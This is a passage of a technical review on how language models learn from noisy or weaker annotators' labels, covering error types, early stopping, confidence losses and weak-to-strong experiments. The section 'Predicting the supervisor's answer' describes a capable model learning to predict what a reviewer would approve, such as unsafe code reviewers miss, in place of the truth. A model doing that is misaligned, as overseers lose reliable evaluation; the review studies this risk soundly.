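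The shift to under-confidence occurred with both kinds of error. At a 20% error rate, accuracy was four points lower with confusable-pair errors than with random errors, but average confidence was nearly the same, at about 72% and 71% respectively.

Khan and Misri had a language model from another family relabel the 1,065 test examples to see which kind of noise is more realistic. Its labels differed from the existing ones on 37 examples, 33 of which were questions with named options. On 16 of those 33, it chose the confusable partner, compared with about nine expected by chance. This suggests that real annotators' errors lie somewhere between the two kinds. At the observed disagreement rate of 3.5%, linear interpolation between the runs gives an estimated drop of 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 if they follow the pairs.

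The confusable-pair result also comes from a single run, and a language model wrote and labelled even the test examples. Khan and Misri derived the pairs from the test set, which may exaggerate the harm. They didn't test a version in which each option's errors all went to one randomly chosen partner, so it isn't clear how much of the harm came from concentrating the errors and how much from choosing options that the model already confuses.

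Many real errors depend on the wording of the individual example, but neither of these kinds of noise does. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) included such errors in a benchmark of 3,224 examples for detecting statements in a model's answer that its source documents contradict or don't support. They trained detectors on several sets of noisy labels and found that errors that depend on the example hurt detection significantly, unlike random errors. Zhu and colleagues (2022) had reported the same contrast for text classification with BERT, an early pretrained language model.

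### What an annotator is worth to a given student

If the harm of an error depends on whether the student can learn it, accuracy alone can't determine which annotator is best. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that are linear in the labels, such as a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. In the simplest case, such a student acts as a filter. It reproduces the part of the labels that it can represent and drops the rest. Its error is therefore

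student's error = error with true labels + the part of the annotator's error that the student can represent

Li and Cai give an example with two cases in which the annotators' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would arise if the annotator's error were the sum of two unrelated parts, of size 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even if trained on true labels. A student that can represent only the part of size 1 would then have an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its annotator's, while one that can represent only the part of size 4 would have a higher error of 2 + 4 = 6.

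An annotator with large errors that the student filters out can therefore be a better teacher than one with small errors that the student learns. The usual methods for combining annotators give most weight to those with the smallest errors. Li and Cai prove that weighting by the annotators' own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by how far the student's error exceeds what it would be with true labels.

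Even with unlimited unlabelled data, agreement between annotators isn't enough to determine whether training on their labels will reduce error. Li and Cai construct two situations that have the same inputs, the same answers from both annotators and the same trained students, and differ only in the unseen truth. In the first situation, training on the first annotator's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the second, it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The best weights for the two annotators are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first situation, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the second.

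Some true labels are therefore necessary. The number needed to choose the weights depends mainly on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of annotators. It doesn't depend on how many features the student has. These results don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, where the student is not linear in the labels and may learn new features.

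Goel and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. They measured how similar the annotator's and student's answers were before the student trained on the labels, using the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. On two-option questions, two models that are each 90% accurate would then agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

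Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained less from training when they were more similar to their annotators (correlation −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a much more accurate annotator. After controlling for the gap in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues caution that they did not vary similarity while holding everything else fixed, so this doesn't show that similarity itself reduces the gain.

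In the extreme case, a model trains on its own labels. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) compared several ways for a model that reads images and text to improve itself without outside labels. Some methods sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, the model often answered "unanswerable" when an answer was visible. "Unanswerable" was the most common answer in 99.2% of training steps, so training reinforced this error.

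Kaya and colleagues also measured whether wrong labels fell on questions the model already got wrong, using a separate model to judge the labels. For the methods that used votes or the model's own judgement, the rate of wrong labels was 22 to 79 percentage points higher on questions the model answered incorrectly than on questions it answered correctly. For their own method, which fixes an answer first and then generates an image to match it, the rate was 6.5 points lower on the questions the model answered incorrectly.

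The proposed method corrected 14.4% of the model's initial mistakes, compared with 9.3% for the best alternative. But only 12% of its labels were wrong, compared with 33–38% for the alternatives. Its advantage could therefore come from where the errors fall, from having fewer of them, or both.

### Spurious correlations

Systematic errors often come from a *spurious correlation*, in which a feature usually accompanies a class but doesn't define it. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier may learn to classify by the background instead of the animal. It then makes predictable errors on a *minority group*, such as cows in a desert.

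Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how the student's learning depends on the minority group's share of the annotator's training data and its share of the data that the annotator labels for the student. In their mathematical model, the student outperforms its annotator whenever the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. If the groups differ enough and the shares are 40% and 10%, the student can do worse than its annotator no matter how many labels it receives.

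Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, using pairs of pretrained models and training only the final layer of each. When the annotator's training data were balanced, the student gained more as the minority group in its own data grew. But when the annotator had learned from imbalanced data, making the student's data more balanced reduced the gain. In Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background, the minority group made up 5% of the original training set. The student gained when its own data had the same minority share, and the gain fell as that share rose towards 50%.

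Despite the usual advice to balance training data, doing so without correcting the labels can strengthen a systematic error. A likely reason is that a biased annotator makes most of its errors on the minority group, so the extra examples from that group mostly teach the student model the annotator's shortcut.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples about which it is most confident after the first round of training. They also replace cross-entropy with the loss

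(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the student gives to the annotator's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss pushes less hard when the student strongly disagrees with a label. At q = 0.5, a label with probability 0.01 has a loss of 1.8, compared with 4.6 under cross-entropy. The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% per dataset, and both parts of it contributed.

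When the annotator was biased and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident examples tended to remove the minority group. The remedy may therefore work partly by discarding the examples the annotator labels worst. It might not work for language models, because Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on language tasks, without the selection step, and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

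### Predicting the supervisor's answer

A sufficiently capable student might learn to model the annotator itself, a worry Christiano and colleagues raised in 2022 about models that learn from human judgements. Suppose reviewers label computer code as safe or unsafe and reliably miss one kind of flaw. A model that can recognise both the flaw and the reviewers' tendency to miss it could learn to predict either whether the code is safe or whether a reviewer would call it safe. These predictions match wherever the reviewers are right, but predicting the reviewer's label gives a lower loss where they are wrong.

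Burns and colleagues call the second outcome the *human simulator*. They point out that with unlimited labels, a student that simply fits them should imitate its annotator perfectly and have a PGR of zero. To test how much the results depend on the difficulty of imitation, they made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the annotator's label and asked for the student's opinion. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding the confidence term to the loss raised it to only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. In most cases the students learned to copy the stated label, although they could have ignored it and answered the question.

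However, larger students copied fewer errors when the labels weren't in the text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests this is because training tends to find a simple rule that fits the labels, and pretraining affects which rules are simple for a given model. If the model already represents the true distinction well, that distinction alone may be simpler than the distinction plus a list of the annotator's mistakes. As support, the paper cites Burns and colleagues' finding that students did better after first training on unlabeled text from the task.

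This argument depends on the annotator's mistakes being hard for the student to represent. That was plausible for the models of 2023, whose pretraining hadn't specifically taught them to predict the outputs of small classifiers. Human mistakes may differ because a model trained on human writing has seen common misconceptions many times and may represent them as easily as the truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may therefore understate how large the problem will be.

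As language models improve, they make fewer errors as annotators but may also become harder to learn from, because a capable student may already share more of the errors that remain. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, matching each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance at their level of accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as annotators.

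The evidence against imitation therefore comes mainly from annotators whose mistakes were unfamiliar to the student. A more direct test would use people whose mistakes are common in the pretraining text. For example, Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade pupils supervise a strong model.

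## When during training the errors are learned

A student first learns patterns that many examples share, especially those that its pretraining has made easy to recognise. Its accuracy on new text then levels off. If training continues, the student starts to reproduce the wrong labels, and its accuracy often falls.

The student learns random errors late in training, because it has to memorise them one by one. It can learn systematic errors much earlier, sometimes before it has seen the whole dataset once, because they form a pattern. This difference determines how much a developer gains by stopping early and which held-out labels can show when to stop.

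### Why random errors come last

Suppose 80 of 100 similar positive film reviews have the label "positive" and a random 20 have the label "negative". Training first moves the student towards a probability of 0.8 for "positive", because the right labels outweigh the wrong ones until it reaches that probability.

Once the student has learned the patterns that the reviews share, it can lower the loss further only by associating the wrong label on each mislabelled review with a detail peculiar to that review, such as an actor's name. Each of these associations appears in only one review, so the student usually needs several passes over the data, called *epochs*, to learn them.

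Suppose instead that the 20 wrong labels all belong to reviews with a double negative. A student that can recognise double negatives has 20 examples that link this feature to the wrong label. It can separate these reviews from the rest and fit both groups without memorising any single review.

### Fitting, settling and memorising

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed the learning of random errors in BERT. They fine-tuned it to find names in news text after shuffling up to half of the training labels, and saw three phases:

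- *Fitting*: accuracy rises quickly on both the training data and held-out text.
- *Settling*: both scores stay nearly flat. The more noise there is, the shorter this phase.
- *Memorisation*: the student learns the wrong labels, so its score on the training data rises while its score on held-out text falls.

During the settling phase, BERT predicted the true labels of the mislabelled words. In the third and fourth epochs it learned practically no new examples at any noise level. With 30% noise, its held-out score in this phase was only 0.9% lower than without noise. The mislabelled examples also had noticeably higher loss, and sorting all the examples into two clusters by loss identified them with an F1 above 0.9.

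RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same type as BERT, went through the same phases. A network with BERT's architecture but random starting weights had no distinct settling phase, so Tänzer and colleagues attribute that phase mostly to pretraining.

BERT's resistance to isolated errors also kept it from learning correct labels that were rare. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most sentences containing place names, BERT needed about 25 such sentences to start recognising places and about 100 to do it well. For the same reason, a model may not learn a systematic error that occurs only a few times in a dataset.

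The same order of events can occur without pretraining. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with a random wrong answer. They scored the first digit of each answer. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct digit on nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers for them. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still getting almost every new sum right. Presumably the many correct examples of a simple rule had the same effect here as pretraining has on BERT.

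Du and colleagues also read off the digit that each layer's internal state favoured as the trained model worked towards a memorised answer. Just before the final layer, the favoured digit was the correct one for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised one for about a tenth, but the final layer produced the memorised digit almost every time. The model was still adding the numbers and then overriding the result. In a second task, the model answered questions of the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". Erasing the mentor's identity from its internal state made it worse at recalling memorised wrong answers too, though the model could in principle have stored those without working out who the mentor was.

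This helps explain why memorising a few wrong labels can do little harm to answers on new inputs. However, Du and colleagues studied low noise rates, and they expect the harm to grow with the rate. They also point out that the order can be reversed, as in *grokking*, where a network memorises its training data first and learns the general rule much later.

### Learning the annotator's rule in a single pass

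In their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues trained language models on labels from smaller models. One task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. When the student was much larger than its annotator, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. Memorising individual labels is a poor explanation for this fall, because it usually takes repetition and the student had not yet seen any example twice. The student was probably learning something that the annotator's errors had in common. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising throughout training.

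To measure how much this hurt performance, Burns and colleagues used the true test labels to choose when to stop training. Compared with the end of training, this raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the chatbot task. A developer without true labels couldn't do this, and choosing the best of many measurements slightly overstates the gain. Still, the students were often better partway through training than at the end.

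In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared when a model learns real and simulated label errors. They collected six sets of noisy labels for the names in 5,885 news sentences, supplied by experts, crowd workers, a knowledge base, a set of rules and GPT-3.5. Noise rates ranged from 5.5% for the experts to 45.6% for GPT-3.5. For each set, they also made a simulated version that kept each class's pattern of confusion but chose the mislabeled words at random. They then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a large multilingual model, for 100 epochs and scored it on the training sentences after each one, against both the noisy and the true labels.

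With simulated errors, the student at first matched the true labels better than the noisy ones it was training on, and memorised the errors much later. With real errors, it matched the noisy labels better at every measurement. A smaller model and one without pretraining did the same. Even stopping at the ideal point, chosen with true test labels, raised average F1 by only 0.6 points over ordinary training for ten epochs.

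Merdjanovska and colleagues call this immediate memorisation, but they attribute it to learnable patterns in the errors. If GPT-3.5 keeps marking the same kinds of ordinary noun as names, for example, the student model can learn the same error without memorising any single sentence. Final accuracy also differed most for the GPT-3.5 labels, with an F1 of 62.6 after training on the real errors and 68.6 after training on the simulated ones.

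### How much pretraining it takes to resist a rule

Students can still resist systematic errors for a while if their pretraining has prepared them for the task. The best evidence comes from *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which studied labels made mostly by simple rules. It used eight English datasets from the WRENCH collection. Four involve classifying texts (news topics, film reviews, business reviews and types of question), two involve identifying relations between things mentioned in a sentence, and two involve finding names. The training sets range from about 1,700 to 115,000 examples.

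One rule labels a film review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Another labels a review negative if it contains a phrase such as "than this" or "than the movie", presumably because reviewers often write that some other film was better. A rule for people's names searches for any of 7,559 first names followed by a capitalised word. A majority vote among the rules was right on 74% of the film reviews, 81% of the news articles and 55% of the examples in a dataset about chemicals and proteins.

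Most of the experiments used RoBERTa-base as the student. To test the role of pretraining, Zhu and colleagues compared it with two versions pretrained on 10 million and 1 million words. The original was pretrained on 100 billion, by their count. They fine-tuned all three on the noisy labels alone and scored them during training on test examples with both kinds of label.

The two versions with little pretraining matched the noisy labels better than the true ones throughout training, and they struggled to become more accurate than the rules. The original RoBERTa matched the true labels better early in training, then moved towards the noisy ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extensive pretraining makes a model more likely to learn general features of language than the superficial cues the rules use. For example, a student that already represents praise well can fit many of the labels by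 detecting praise before it learns which words trigger the rules.

The version trained on 1 million words was also a smaller network, so its result mixes the effects of less pretraining and smaller size. The comparison between 10 million and 100 billion words is cleaner because both models have the same architecture. But those amounts differ by a factor of ten thousand, so the comparison doesn't show how much pretraining is enough, or whether a little text from the right domain could replace a lot of general text.

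The early advantage of true labels here seems to conflict with *NoiseBench*, where a well-pretrained model followed the real errors from the start. This is possibly because Merdjanovska and colleagues first measured the student after a full epoch, when a brief early lead might already have disappeared. They also scored it on its own training sentences, where any memorising favours the noisy labels, while Zhu and colleagues used separate test examples. In both experiments, a student trained for long enough ended up closer to the annotator's labels than to the true ones.

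### Which labels can show when to stop

If accuracy peaks before the end of training, early stopping should help. This usually means scoring the student on held-out data at intervals and keeping the best checkpoint. When an automatic annotator has labelled all the data, the held-out labels are noisy too, and two sets of experiments from the same research group seem to give conflicting results on whether that matters.

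In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found that noisy held-out labels were good enough for deciding when to stop training if the errors were random. On news articles in four classes with 40% random errors, stopping by noisy labels gave a test accuracy within 0.1 points of stopping by true ones. The difference grew to about two points at 70% noise. Stopping by noisy labels failed in Zhu and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where rules produced the labels. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and four methods designed for noisy labels, and used the held-out data to choose both the training settings and the stopping point. Every method beat the rules on average when the held-out labels were true, but when those labels came from the same rules, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

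The kind of error explains the difference. With two classes, if random errors flip fewer than half of the held-out labels, the most accurate checkpoint still has the highest expected agreement with them. Memorising training errors doesn't raise the score, because the errors in the held-out labels are random and independent of those in the training labels. The noise does shrink the differences between checkpoints, so their ranking may be wrong on a small held-out set, which fits the larger losses at high noise rates.

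The keyword program mislabels every review that contains a double negative, which is 10% of all reviews, and this reverses the ranking. The table shows three checkpoints of a student that gradually learns this error.

| Double negatives the student gets wrong | True accuracy | Agreement with the program's held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Half | 95% | 95% |
| All | 90% | 100% |

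Using the annotator's labels to decide when to stop training selects the worst of the three. The held-out data contain the same error as the training data, so learning the error improves the held-out score.

The 2022 experiments already contained a hint of this. They used datasets with random errors, but also news headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa labelled by keyword rules. For example, the rules labelled a headline "Africa" if it named an African country or its capital. The next table compares BERT's test accuracy after training until the loss stopped falling with its test accuracy at the checkpoint selected using noisy held-out labels.

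| Data and errors | Trained to the end | Stopped by noisy labels | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news, 40% random | 84.5% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| English news, 70% random | 43.8% | 85.5% | 94.4% |
| Yorùbá headlines, 33% from rules | 63.9% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| Hausa headlines, 50% from rules | 47.0% | 47.0% | 83.6% |

Early stopping nearly doubled accuracy on the English articles with 70% random errors but barely improved it on the headlines. Using true held-out labels to choose when to stop would have changed the results on the headlines by only one or two points on average, so no checkpoint came near the accuracy of a student trained on true labels. In Hausa, most of the headlines labeled "Nigeria" belonged to other classes, and early stopping can't help a student when its training data has more wrong labels than right ones for the same kind of text.

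In *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis that brings these experiments together, Zhu (2025) distinguishes errors that depend on the input from errors that don't. One measure of the difference is how often a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one when training stops. This was 96% on the English articles with 70% random errors, 77% on the Yorùbá headlines and 65% on the Hausa ones, where 50% would mean that loss is no help in telling wrong labels from right ones. On the headlines, BERT had evidently fitted many of the rules' mistakes along with their correct labels. Zhu adds that pretrained models often fit such mistakes faster than correct labels.

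Labels from a small model seem to fall between these cases. Burns and colleagues found that using true labels to decide when to stop training gave a PGR about 10 points higher than using the annotator's labels, and 15 points higher than not stopping early. The annotator's labels therefore gave roughly a third of the benefit that true labels did.

A small number of true labels is enough to choose when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, a handful per class usually made the methods for training on noisy labels more accurate than the rules that produced those labels. The benefit levelled off at about 30 true labels per class, or 200 labelled sentences for finding names. However, training directly on the true labels is often a better use of them.

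### Newer models and low-rank fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and its relatives, which are tiny by current standards. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) extends part of it to text-generating models, though the ones it uses, GPT-2, Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (7 billion), are not recent either. The experiments corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples for review classification, question answering and translation. Wrong labels did far more damage than typing or grammatical errors in the input, which sometimes improved the results slightly. With 40% of the review labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 58% for Qwen2 and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2.

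The damage appeared mainly in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task, while the early layers changed little. This is compatible with *Reason to Rote*, where the last layer overrides a correct calculation. But all the wrong labels were random, and the measurements cover only the finished models. They can't show whether the students were more accurate earlier in training, or whether they had too few examples to average out so much noise. Some scores also vary erratically. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points mean little.

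Limiting how much training can change the student might slow its memorisation of errors. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) does this by freezing the pretrained weights and adding the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The evidence that LoRA resists noisy labels is mixed. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kim and Lee found in 2024 that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%, which they attributed to a reduced capacity to memorise. In the 2026 experiments, LoRA showed no such advantage on GPT-2. With 40% of the review labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. Qwen2, whose accuracy on the reviews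 fell most, was also fine-tuned with a version of LoRA.

Burns and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks on labels from smaller models and saw no improvement. A low-rank update may have too little capacity to store thousands of unrelated errors, but it may well be able to store a rule such as "treat double negatives as criticism", because that is a single change that applies to many examples.

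## Measured cases of a model outperforming its annotator

In 2020, Smit and colleagues trained a student model only on labels from CheXpert, a program that uses hand-written rules to label chest X-ray reports for 14 observations. They then compared the student and CheXpert with a radiologist. This is a hard test of whether a student can outperform its annotator, because CheXpert's errors follow patterns and a student would be expected to copy most of them.

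### A student of hand-written rules

Smit and colleagues took their training data from the CheXpert collection. They removed repeat reports on the same patients and 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled, which left 190,460 reports with the program's labels. The student was BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters and a separate output layer for each observation. They trained it for eight epochs on 85% of the reports and used the program's labels on the other 15% to choose which checkpoint to keep. Radiologists labelled the test set by hand, and it contained 687 reports from a different institution.

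The student's F1 was 0.755 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.774) and the program's was 0.743 (0.719 to 0.764). The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. A report-by-report comparison would be more sensitive, but Smit and colleagues give one only for their final system, CheXbert, which also had medical pretraining and later training on expert labels.

The raw counts are even closer. Of the 9,618 labels in the test set (687 × 14), the student got only eight more right than the program did. It got 14 more negative labels and 16 more uncertain ones right, but 22 fewer positive ones. On held-out reports from the training collection, its F1 against the program's own labels was 0.977, so it had mostly learned to imitate the program.

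The examples below show errors that the student avoided, errors that it introduced and errors that it copied.

| Wording in the report | Program | Student | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cariomegaly" (a misspelling of "cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart) | Blank | Positive | Positive |
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" (for fracture) | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" | Positive | Uncertain | Positive |
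| "mild cardiomegaly" | Positive | Uncertain | Positive |
| "mildly enlarged heart" | Blank | Blank | Positive |
| "interval removal of PICC lines" (for support devices) | Positive | Positive | Negative |

The program handles most negations and expressions of doubt correctly. The student seems to have learned general patterns of negation and doubt from these cases and applied them to wordings that no rule covers. This generalization probably also caused its new errors, since "and/or" resembles an expression of doubt. But if the program never treats "removal" as a negation, the student could not have learned to do so from the program's labels.

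### A closer copy of the same rules

McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXpert++*, trained another student on the program's labels, aiming to imitate the program with a faster model that also gives probabilities. They used a version of BERT pretrained on clinical notes and trained it on 602,855 sentences from X-ray reports. On 29,166 held-out sentences, it matched the program's label 99.81% of the time, averaged over the 14 observations. Always choosing the most common label for each observation would have matched about 91% of the time, because most sentences mention few of the observations.

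This leaves roughly 770 disagreements. A clinician on the team judged about 500 of them without knowing which label came from which system. The clinician preferred the student's label in 60% of cases and the program's in 27%, and considered both wrong in 12%. The student did best on pneumothorax, where the clinician preferred its label 76% of the time. The program did better than the student on lung lesions and a category for miscellaneous pleural conditions, but those results come from only nine and eight sentences, respectively.

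If these shares hold for all the disagreements, the student is more accurate than the program by about 0.19 × (0.60 − 0.27), or 0.06 percentage points. The program makes far more errors than that. McDermott and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation on 687 reports in which the program's F1 was 0.565 for negations and 0.470 for expressions of uncertainty. The student was usually right when it disagreed with the program, but it disagreed so rarely that it must have copied nearly all the program's errors.

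### Language tasks, chess and chat preferences

Students have outperformed small language models by much more than they outperformed these rules. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The experiments covered 22 language tasks, including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, each converted to a choice between two answers. Students outperformed their annotators in virtually every setting. The PGR was above 0.2 even when a very small model labelled the data for a very large one. It rose with the size of either model, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

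Chess puzzles, in which the models read the moves of a game and had to produce the best next move, gave the opposite trend. For a given annotator, the PGR fell as the student grew. It was close to zero with the smallest annotators and exceeded 0.4 only when the two models were close in size. Some students with much smaller annotators even found the right move less often than before fine-tuning. The PGR can be positive despite such a loss, because it compares the student with its annotator and not with its own earlier performance.

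Since small gaps worked better in chess, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a third, which did the same for the final student. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only a little on the language tasks.

The third task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as *reward models* do when they score answers during reinforcement learning. The PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the models were similar in size. Training in steps didn't help. Burns and colleagues could not explain why this task was so much harder than the language tasks.

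### The confidence loss

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to the loss rewards the student for standing by its own answer, even when the annotator disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, annotator) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Training with this formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a label equal to (1 − α) times the annotator's probability plus α times the student's own answer.

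Suppose the annotator gives the answer "true" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3, which would reverse its answer. With α = 0.5, the blended label is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but keeps its answer. With α = 0.75, the blended label is 0.825, and the student becomes slightly more confident.

The loss reinforces wrong answers in the same way, so it helps only if the student is right more often than not when it disagrees with the annotator. Burns and colleagues started with α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This gives the student time to learn the task before its own answers count. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch was rounded to "true". That works for tasks with few classes of known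 size, but it is hard to apply to text generation.

With the smallest annotator and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With small students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets where larger models performed worse than smaller ones even with true labels.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the same loss on a smaller student, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2023. It used three question-answering tasks and two annotators.

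| Annotator | Task | Annotator's accuracy | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the loss helped when the student learned from the better annotator. With the weaker annotator, GPT-2, the loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2 itself. Ordinary training on GPT-2's labels had brought the student to 65.9%, only one point above GPT-2, so the student's own answers were probably too unreliable to be worth reinforcing.

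Lang and colleagues trained the student on other datasets, with true labels, to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. Where the predicted probability exceeded 0.8, they replaced the annotator's label with the student's answer. They blended the remaining labels with those of similar questions. This method gave the highest PGR in all six comparisons, including 0.15 on BoolQ with GPT-2's labels and 0.71 on SciQ with Qwen-1.8B's. Unlike the confidence loss, it needs true labels from related tasks.

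### Other methods on open models

EleutherAI used two models from 2024 for its repetition of the experiment. Qwen1.5, with half a billion parameters, labelled the data, and the student was Llama 3, with eight billion. The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left a gap to recover. EleutherAI then tried to raise it:

- The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
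- Two alternative losses were no better than cross-entropy. One penalised uncertain predictions, and the other trained only on examples about which the student was unsure.
- Simple classifiers learned the annotator's labels from the student's internal activations. EleutherAI used them to answer the test questions directly, to relabel the training data, or to remove roughly the tenth of the examples where they disagreed most with the annotator. All three generally did worse than ordinary training, though they won on some datasets.

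The confidence loss came closest to working. It beat cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the average benefit could be zero. This is consistent with the large gains reported in 2023, since EleutherAI estimates that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect with models of comparable size.

EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Chat preferences leave more room for improvement, at least with small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to label chat preferences for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). Two researchers spent a week tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total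 of 800 hours and reached 0.97.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the annotator is to be wrong on each example. It combines this estimate with the untrained student's preference to produce a corrected label, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the text. This resembles the filtering that failed for EleutherAI but removes far more data.

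The methods didn't work equally well on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the same experiments, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code. They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using preference data from Anthropic's production training, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. Again, the model's untrained preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

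### What the student could do before training

These methods draw on what the student already knows, so its score before training matters. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report that score alongside the usual ones in *Trust Functions*. They used the smallest Qwen3 model and the smallest OLMo2 model to label multiple-choice questions for larger ones. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the PGR calculated from the other columns.

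| Student | Annotator | Student before training | Trained on annotator's labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.97 |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 |

All four PGRs are high partly because each student had most of its lead over its annotator before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student's score. By that measure, the annotator's labels gave Qwen3-14B 87% of the improvement that true labels would have given, and OLMo2-13B only 12%. The larger OLMo2 model benefited less than the smaller one, although their PGRs are almost the same.

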